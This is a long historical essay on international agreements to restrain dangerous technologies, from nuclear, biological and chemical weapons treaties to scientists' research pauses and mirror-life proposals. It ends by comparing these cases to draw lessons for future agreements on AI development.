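Some officials and scientists wanted to share information much more widely. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. The same year Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing the science and keeping only manufacturing and military details secret.

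In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report for the State Department. They thought that inspection alone would fail, because a country could secretly divert material from a peaceful plant to a bomb. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. A national uranium mine would then be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge a country's intentions. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement instead of immediate punishment.

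Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as his negotiator, changed the plan before presenting it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
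| **Who runs dangerous plants** | An international authority, which also owns all mines | The authority, but private firms can mine and refine uranium | Each state |
| **When American bombs go** | At the end of a series of stages | At the end of a series of stages | Within three months |
| **Punishment for cheating** | Not specified | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
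| **Security Council veto** | Left alone | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The order of the stages caused much of the trouble. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources while the United States went on making bombs. If the talks then broke down, the Americans would keep both their bombs and what they had learned from the survey. Gromyko's order put the risk on the United States, which would disarm before anyone had shown that inspection worked.

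Baruch's own priority was to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect violators. This was probably a waste of effort because, as Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace pointed out, other countries would be free to act against a violator, even by going to war, whatever the Council decided.

At the end of December 1946, ten countries on the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, its abstention amounted to a rejection.

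Zaidi and Dafoe argue that international control failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough:

- **Stalin wanted a bomb.** He had committed himself to building one after August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.
- **American leaders did not want to give theirs up.** They relied on it to offset the much larger Soviet army. By the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda purposes.
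- **No inspection could satisfy both sides.** This is the transparency–security trade-off of Coe and Vaynman. An inspector who could find a secret Soviet bomb programme could also show American bombers where it was.
- **American policy was confused.** Truman appointed Baruch largely to please Congress, and soon regretted it.

Better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, as Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude. A more skilful negotiator could have dropped the argument about the veto, but Stalin would still have wanted a bomb. It is harder to say how much the trade-off mattered, because if neither government wanted an agreement, the episode can't show whether fear of inspection would have stopped two governments that wanted one.

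The Soviet government had good reason to fear an American attack. Several American generals and journalists favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. Zaidi and Dafoe think an attack would have become more realistic if American leaders had known where the Soviet nuclear facilities were and how quickly the programme was advancing.

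Better information about Soviet capabilities could have pushed the Americans toward either a deal or an attack. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to build a bomb soon, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. A more accurate estimate would have made the monopoly look less valuable and a deal more attractive, but it would also have strengthened the argument for attacking before the Soviets had a bomb.

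### Inspectors, treaties and the end of New START

In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a more modest body than the authority Baruch had proposed. It inspects nuclear plants but leaves states to own and run them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

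Like auditors, the inspectors weigh and measure nuclear material, fit seals and cameras, and compare the results with the state's own accounts. They aim to notice quickly if a "significant quantity" goes missing. The agency defines this as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The trade-off is milder here because these states should have no nuclear weapons to hide and the inspectors concentrate on civilian plants. The five nuclear powers admit the agency only to sites they choose.

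Inspectors at first mostly checked the material that states had declared, which left a serious gap. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, but states can decline to sign it. Fear of attack can also lead states to stop cooperating with inspectors. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran accused the agency of helping to make the attacks possible and suspended cooperation with it.

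The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missiles in 1988, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit their long-range forces. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each country could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could check how many warheads were on a missile, which a satellite photograph of its silo can't show.

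The United States and Russia halted inspections under New START in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty and its limits expired on 5 February 2026. A couple of days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But *Садитесь, тройка!*, a later article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that for the first time since the 1970s the two countries had no treaty limits, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new agreement. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but the Americans did not accept because China was enlarging its arsenal and they wanted any new agreement to include China. Before the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, Beijing still said it was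 too early to join because its arsenal was much smaller.

A few Cold War agreements survive. One from 1971 requires the United States and Russia to warn each other immediately about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon or look like an attack. It does not limit either side's weapons, so neither has to count the other's missiles. Such an agreement is easier to keep when relations are bad, partly for that reason and partly because both sides would suffer from a war that began by mistake.

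### Making an enemy's weapons safer

The United States has sometimes gone further and helped a rival control its own nuclear weapons. A missile launched by a Soviet officer without permission would probably have hit the United States or one of its allies, so the Americans had a selfish reason to prevent such a launch.

In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech at a conference in Michigan, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them. He revealed what they did but not how they worked. The details would have shown Soviet engineers something about the weapons, and perhaps how to disable them. The Soviet Union did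 adopt similar controls. But its leaders already had strong reasons to keep their officers from launching weapons without orders, so the speech may have made little difference.

Locks can also lead to risk compensation, since a country that trusts them may spread its weapons among more bases or keep more of them ready to fire. The United States found it easier to station weapons on allied territory once the weapons had locks.

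Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that successful sharing between rivals depends on the complexity of the technology as well as on politics. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech. A complicated system also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers find hard to write down and usually teach by working together. Working together brings foreign experts close to secret sites, so the scientists on each side need to trust each other, and that trust takes years to build.

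American help to Russia fits this account. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out methods of checking compliance with a treaty. Some of them met again after the Soviet Union began to collapse in 1991. That year Congress set aside up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. In Russia, scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on fences, sensors and ways of accounting for nuclear material. The Americans also supplied armoured blankets and secure railway wagons for moving warheads, which they could do without seeing inside the warheads. The wider programme helped take more than 7,500 warheads out of service. Russia ended most of the joint work on nuclear security in 2014, after relations broke down over Ukraine.

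The United States shared less with China. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together on the protection of nuclear material in the mid-1990s, but stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. After 2001 the United States reportedly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons, but American officials hesitated to share the design of the locks, and Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

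These cases only partly support Ding's argument. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and friendly to the United States, so it might have accepted help even if the scientists had never met. The cases still suggest that a government should separate the principle of a safeguard from its design, because it can share the principle with almost anybody.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the coded locks as a precedent for helping China with AI safety. It warns that technical help could also advance Chinese AI, and suggests that cooperation on incident reporting and risk management may be safer. It also argues that experts need to build relationships early if their governments are to cooperate later. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation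 in the field, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security. In July 2026 the centre hosted two days of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts.

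## Biological weapons, chemical weapons and genetic engineering

Nuclear inspectors can check a state's records by weighing its plutonium. This method does not work for germs, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample in a few weeks and destroy it even faster. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without providing for any inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. When governments banned chemical weapons in 1993, they agreed to inspections of military bases and private factories. Between the two bans, competing biologists agreed among themselves to postpone some genetic engineering experiments.

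| | Who had to agree | How anybody could check |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Governments | No inspections, only complaints to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Governments, after long talks with industry | Declarations and inspections |
| Limits on genetic engineering (1974–76) | Scientists, then the agencies that funded them | Publications, colleagues and conditions on grants |

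### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers thought germs added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that a ban might keep poorer countries from acquiring a cheap substitute for one. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members promise not to develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or amounts that peaceful work does not justify. They may keep small amounts to develop vaccines and other defences. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

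The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons under the cover of making civilian drugs and vaccines. According to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

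They had an earlier clue on 2 April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Alibek, who heard the story from colleagues, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and left a note, but a supervisor did not copy it into the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records. The authorities hid what had happened at the laboratory even from the doctors treating the victims.

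The United States raised its suspicions in 1980 but had no right to send inspectors. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon to end the American programme, found the Soviet claim that tainted meat had caused the outbreak plausible when officials presented it in 1988. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city, where two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. The team worked out where the victims had been on 2 April. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Meselson and his colleagues, showed that most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the laboratory.

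### What the Soviet Union believed

Soviet officials may have broken the treaty because they thought the Americans were breaking it too. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues took this for granted. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or used for other work. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American counter-intelligence had encouraged the mistake by feeding the Soviet Union false reports of a secret American biological weapons programme.

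Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe another motive in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Soviet biology had fallen far behind, partly because Stalin had backed a crank theory of heredity. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the military and the party that genetics could produce new weapons, which brought his field money it would not otherwise have received. The Soviet Union had also been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, long before the American programme began.

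Both motives could have played a part. The scientists' ambitions explain why the programme grew so large, and fear of the Americans helped its staff justify it to themselves. It is less clear that the leaders who approved it were sincerely afraid. If they were, a way to inspect American laboratories might have changed their minds, but if they wanted an advantage, only inspections of their own laboratories would have helped.

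Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons did little to reassure the Soviet Union about American intentions, because the American government did not think it needed them. A Soviet planner could reasonably suspect that an aggressive United States would have made the same announcement.

### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare the laboratories and factories most relevant to the treaty and to admit inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of American biodefence and American companies.

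The first objection has some merit. Suppose that 1,000 sites around the world could make biological weapons, and two of them do. If inspectors catch 80% of violators but wrongly suspect 1% of honest sites, they will raise about ten false alarms and find fewer than two real violations. They could inspect the suspicious sites more closely, but that would expose more secrets. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect inspections would make it harder to hide a programme as large as Biopreparat.

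About six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed that the American government had been running secret defensive projects. In one, officials built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The government considered this legal, but other countries would probably have been alarmed to find such a factory in Russia.

Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the text of the group's report by the end of the August 2026 session. But the group decides by consensus, and agreement on a paragraph binds nobody until the whole report passes. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United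 States has questioned references to legally binding verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes a dispute between states that want easier access to materials and expertise for peaceful work and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports.

The group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Even if the group succeeds, there will be no inspections yet. The draft would set up one body to review new science, another to help members cooperate, and a further working group to discuss verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned delegates that failure could undo all the work of recent years.

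### Inspectors in private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, now has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under the eyes of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They must also declare factories that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals, since many ingredients of weapons have ordinary uses in products such as pesticides and inks. The treaty allows two main kinds of inspection:

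- **Routine inspections** cover declared sites. Inspectors compare what a factory is doing with what the state declared.
- **Challenge inspections** can cover any site, declared or not. Any member can demand one in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an abusive request, which takes a three-quarters majority.

No state demanded a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that demands one looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return. A state that is cheating has several days to clean up before the inspectors get inside. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some states from cheating, but nobody can tell how many.

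Chemical companies could have blocked the Chemical Weapons Convention, because inspectors might see how they made their products. But American manufacturers helped to negotiate it, and some companies opened their plants for trial inspections. They wanted the public to stop associating their industry with poison gas. The treaty also restricts sales to countries that have not joined, and the manufacturers' association warned that the United States could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if it stayed out.

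Inspectors use managed access, as they did at Cold War missile factories. A company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection and keep sensitive documents on its premises. The inspectors' chemical analysers can run in a "blinded" mode, which identifies chemicals relevant to the treaty without revealing what else is in a sample. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the aim as disclosing enough to demonstrate compliance while protecting the rest. Even with these protections, the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty prohibited inspectors from taking samples out of the United States.

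American drug companies were much less welcoming to the biological protocol. A company's most valuable secret might be a strain of microbe, and a rival could grow it from even a tiny sample. The maker of a bulk chemical has less to fear from a visitor taking samples. The difference in industry support therefore came partly from the technology, not just from better diplomacy.

### Declared stockpiles and hidden ones

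Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Roper (2023), in *UK National Statement to the Fifth Review Conference*, reported in May that they had destroyed 99% of this stockpile, and the United States destroyed the last of it in Kentucky that July. This was 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, mostly because safe destruction proved slow and expensive. It is still a remarkable result, but it covers only the weapons that states declared.

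Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid some of its weapons and went on using them. By 2021 international investigators had found in eight cases that the regime had used chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *26th OPCW Conference of States Parties*, and members had suspended some of Syria's rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

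The inspectors had known for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not find most of what was missing until Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024. The new government let them back in, and in August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 bombs that Assad's government had hidden. Many questions remain. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported in March that 19 of 26 known problems with the old declaration were unresolved, and that more than 100 sites might have been involved. In January, inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons, but Syrian officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

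Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. In 2018, Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, according to the British government, and in 2020 somebody poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar substance. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. The UK government (2022) complained that Russia had ignored questions about Navalny from 45 countries, although the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to answer such questions.

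The war in Ukraine has exposed another weakness. OPCW laboratories found a riot control agent, which the treaty forbids in war, in samples from the battlefield. The samples do not show who used it, and OPCW staff cannot investigate that outside Syria unless member states authorise it. Ukraine published its own investigation in November 2026, which blamed Russia. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met OPCW standards. Britain has asked other members to support an independent OPCW investigation into who was responsible.

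The inspectors are also short of money. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that members, especially the United States, have been paying their dues late, and that the OPCW may have to cut back its work in Syria.

### Biologists agree to wait

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different species, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

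In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment and to be careful with a third. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The group still wanted to postpone a few experiments.

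The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into detailed rules in June 1976. It began relaxing them in 1979, after tests and several years of work had revealed no special danger, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

These scientists waited even though they were competing for jobs and prizes. A biologist gains little from a discovery that nobody hears about, so anyone who ignored the moratorium would have had to publish evidence of the violation or forgo the credit. In the battery laboratories' prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 5 and mutual restraint 4. If a forbidden result could bring a scientist only anger, racing alone would be worth less than 4, and waiting would be the better choice as long as others waited too.

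The leading scientists also had some control over the tools. Stanley Cohen, also of Stanford, had developed a small ring of DNA that carried foreign genes into bacteria, and he asked colleagues who wanted it to promise not to use it for certain experiments. Scientists also lost little by waiting, because the moratorium lasted only about seven months and did not affect most of biology. Everyone stopped at once, so nobody fell behind. At Asilomar, lawyers warned the scientists on the evening before the final vote that people harmed by an accident could sue them. Many also expected Congress to impose rules if they did not write their own.

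Compliance became harder as the potential rewards grew. By 1977 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, then reported that it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved one. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard needed a laboratory of the highest security, so in 1978 it flew to a British military site, where its experiments failed. The young company Genentech won the race by assembling its insulin genes from chemicals instead of copying human DNA, a method that faced fewer restrictions. The rules therefore held back some competitors but gave an advantage to the one that found the best way to avoid them.

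### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda because they wanted to concentrate on questions about accidents, which they thought scientists could settle in four days. Soviet scientists attended. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect four weeks later, while the Soviet Union was beginning to apply the new genetics to weapons. Discussion at Asilomar is unlikely to have stopped this work, but the work shows how much danger the agenda left out.

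Critics thought scientists had no right to choose those questions alone. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists had been making public policy in private. The activist group Science for the People wanted laboratory workers and the public to take part, since they would share the risks. Historians such as Susan Wright have argued that the scientists reduced a political question to a technical one about containment, and so kept control of their own research. There was also little discussion of money, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. The NIH rules did not bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to them but passed none.

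In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After several months of hearings, the panel let the research go ahead with slightly stricter precautions than the NIH required. This is only one city, but it suggests that outsiders were not too fearful to judge the research, and that the scientists could have shared the decision with them without losing their research.

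James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to believe that the whole exercise had been an overreaction. No known disaster has come from recombinant DNA, but the danger turned out to be smaller than people feared, so this doesn't show that the precautions worked. Asilomar is much better evidence that scientists will accept a short, limited pause than that they can restrain a profitable technology. The critics are probably right that its agenda was too narrow, although a broader one would have made agreement in four days very unlikely.

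### Bird flu and the limits of a pause

Scientists tried another voluntary pause in 2012. The previous year, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and ended it in January 2013 in countries whose governments had set rules for the research.

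Both leading teams signed the agreement to pause, so neither could use the pause to overtake the other. However, they had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm. The pause gave governments time to write rules for later work, but it did not address the results the teams were waiting to publish.

Those results might help somebody make a dangerous virus, but they might also help health officials recognise one in wild birds. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended publishing the papers without the crucial details, and giving those details only to people who needed them. Gregory Breit's committee of physicists had done something similar with fission papers in 1940. This time officials could not find a practical way to decide who would get the details and keep them from everyone else. The board reviewed revised versions in March 2012 and changed its advice, unanimously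 for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Journals published both papers.

In October 2014, after accidents with other pathogens at federal laboratories, the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu and two other viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017 under a new review process. The pause did not depend on the scientists' consent, but it applied only to research that the government funded.

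### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror-image bacterium unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and almost all life uses the same form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. No such bacterium exists, but chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists feared that immune systems would struggle to recognise a mirror-image bacterium and that few natural enemies could control it, so that it might spread through people, animals and plants.

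The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists warning against mirror-image organisms had once hoped to create them, but changed their minds after examining the risks. This is an example of safety information changing the incentives in a race. If the first mirror bacterium could harm its maker as much as anybody else, there is little reason to want to be first. The scientists also acted much earlier in the technology's development than the flu researchers did. They thought mirror life was at least a decade away, so few careers or companies yet depended on it.

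The danger remains uncertain because nobody can test the organism without making it. British government scientific advisers note that its reversed molecules might help it escape immune defences but might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Disagreement about the risk weakens voluntary restraint, because a laboratory that doubts the warning still has a reason to go ahead.

In July 2026, RAND proposed a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises RAND's argument that secrecy would be impractical and destabilising, because the necessary materials and skills are spread around the world. RAND recommends that the United States work openly with China on shared risk assessments and early norms, and then add monitoring and verification. Openness about risks should help, since it gives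 each government a selfish reason to hold back. Verification will be harder, because much of the work towards a mirror bacterium looks the same as work on mirror-image drugs, and RAND expects few reliable warning signs before somebody succeeds.

Scientists and policy experts met in Singapore on 28 September 2026 to discuss what to do about mirror life. They largely agree that nobody should create it, but Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving difficult. Researchers have not yet agreed where useful chemistry should stop. Proposals include refusing to fund work aimed at creating a living mirror cell and screening orders for the materials it would need. There may be some time to act, since Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years.

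## What separates agreements that held from those that failed, and where AI stands

Rivals have kept some agreements to hold back a dangerous technology, broken others, and turned a few down at the start. The differences between these cases give some idea of what an agreement about AI would need. Two more treaties are useful for comparison because both largely worked without inspectors.

### Battleships and refrigerators

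In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large warships, 15 of them unfinished. Three months later the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It capped their fleets of battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 and stopped most construction of new ones for ten years.

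Japan wanted seven tons of warships for every ten American tons, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and learned that it would accept six. Hughes therefore knew how far he could push, which helped him get a deal. But the chief codebreaker, Herbert Yardley, told the story in a 1931 book, which gave Japanese opponents of the treaty a new grievance.

The limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. Some navies understated the weight of their ships, but none built an extra battleship in secret. The navies competed by building cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. A second treaty closed that gap in 1930.

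The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The first version required members to halve their use of CFCs, and later versions phased CFCs out almost entirely. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

The United States had unusually good incentives to join the Montreal Protocol. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett reproduces official American estimates from the 1980s, which put the protocol's benefit to the country at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancers, and its cost at $21 billion. Even if no other country had cut its CFCs, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by cutting its own. That is more than 60 times the cost, so this was far from a prisoner's dilemma.

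More than a dozen rival chemical companies also shared safety information. They split the cost of testing whether substitutes for CFCs were toxic, and all received the results, while each kept developing its own way to make the substitutes.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own CFC production, but anybody with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

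### The cases side by side

| Agreement | Parties | Military value | Does forbidden work look different? | Checks | Information exchanged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 5 | High | Yes | No inspectors | Tonnage and building dates | Mostly held for 14 years |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | 2 that mattered most | Very high | Only under international control | Extremely intrusive | Scientific and technical knowledge, in stages | Never agreed |
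| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Nearly all states | Very high | Partly | Inspectors in civilian plants | Accounts of nuclear material, peaceful technology | Mostly held |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly all states | Disputed | Rarely | No inspectors | Very little | The Soviet Union broke it |
| Pause in genetic engineering (1974) | Leading biologists | Left off the agenda | Yes, once published | Colleagues and journals | Hazards | Held for seven months |
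| INF Treaty (1987) | 2 | High | Mostly | Inspectors at bases and factory gates | Missile numbers and sites | Removed 2,692 missiles, ended in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | All states | Very low | Yes, in the air | Reports and air measurements | Production figures, safety tests | Mostly held |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | Fairly low for nuclear powers | Partly | Inspectors at bases and private factories | Stocks and factories | Declared stocks gone, some hidden |
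| New START (2010) | 2 | Very high | Yes | Up to 18 inspections a year | Warhead and missile counts | Inspections stopped in 2020, expired in 2026 |

Whether an agreement holds seems to depend less on the number of parties than on whether everyone who could build the technology has joined. The Montreal Protocol has held with every state as a party, while the Baruch Plan failed between two. The five countries in the Washington Naval Treaty owned most of the world's battleships, so no outsider could quickly take advantage of their restraint.

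High military value makes an agreement harder to reach, but not impossible. The missile treaties limited some of the most powerful weapons in existence but left each side with enough to deter the other, whereas Baruch's plan would have left neither side with any nuclear weapons.

The naval treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention are probably the most useful pair to compare. Neither had inspectors, but outsiders could see battleships under construction, while they could not see what a Soviet laboratory was making. An agreement therefore needs more inspection when outsiders can see less without it.

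The rivals mostly exchanged capability information, such as tonnages and missile counts, and did not have to explain how to build the weapons they were limiting. AI developers could similarly declare how many chips they own without handing over the design of a model. Figures like these would help each side check on the other, but in a close and decisive race with no agreement, they could make the racers more reckless.

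### Two wider studies

Vaynman and Volpe compared modern armament technologies by how easy it is to tell military uses from civilian ones and by integration, meaning how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the two uses look alike and the technology is widespread, inspectors have to search many places closely. Vaynman and Volpe find the prospects for cooperation worst in that case, which is also when the transparency–security trade-off is most severe.

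Battleships and biological weapons fit this pattern well. Chemical weapons fit it less well, because a pesticide factory can look much like a nerve gas factory and the chemical industry is huge, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. Governments with nuclear weapons had little need for poison gas, and chemical manufacturers wanted the treaty, which probably made up for these difficulties.

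In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth review past attempts to restrict weapons. They ask whether states wanted a limit, which depends on a weapon's military value and how horrible or destabilising it seems. They also ask whether the limit was practical, which depends on how clearly it is defined, whether states can verify compliance and how many countries have to take part.

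Poison gas shows why a clear line matters. European powers banned shells that spread it in 1899, then broke the ban in the First World War. In the Second, the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other in battle, largely because they feared retaliation. No inspectors enforced this restraint, but soldiers would have noticed a gas attack at once. A rule of "no gas" was also harder to dispute than one that allowed small amounts would have been.

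### How far to trust the comparison

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of the five features in the table (leaving out the outcome). Even if each feature could take only two values, there would be 32 possible combinations, and nine cases could cover fewer than a third of them.

States also choose which agreements to sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states often comply because a treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty that everybody keeps may therefore have changed little. Hughes, for example, gave up ships that Congress might have refused to pay for.

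Secret violations distort the comparison further. In 1988, before Pasechnik's defection, many people would have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, despite one suspicious outbreak. Some of the agreements listed as successes in the table may also have been violated without anyone finding out. Undetected cheating is most likely where checks are weakest, so the comparison tends to make weak checks look more effective than they are.

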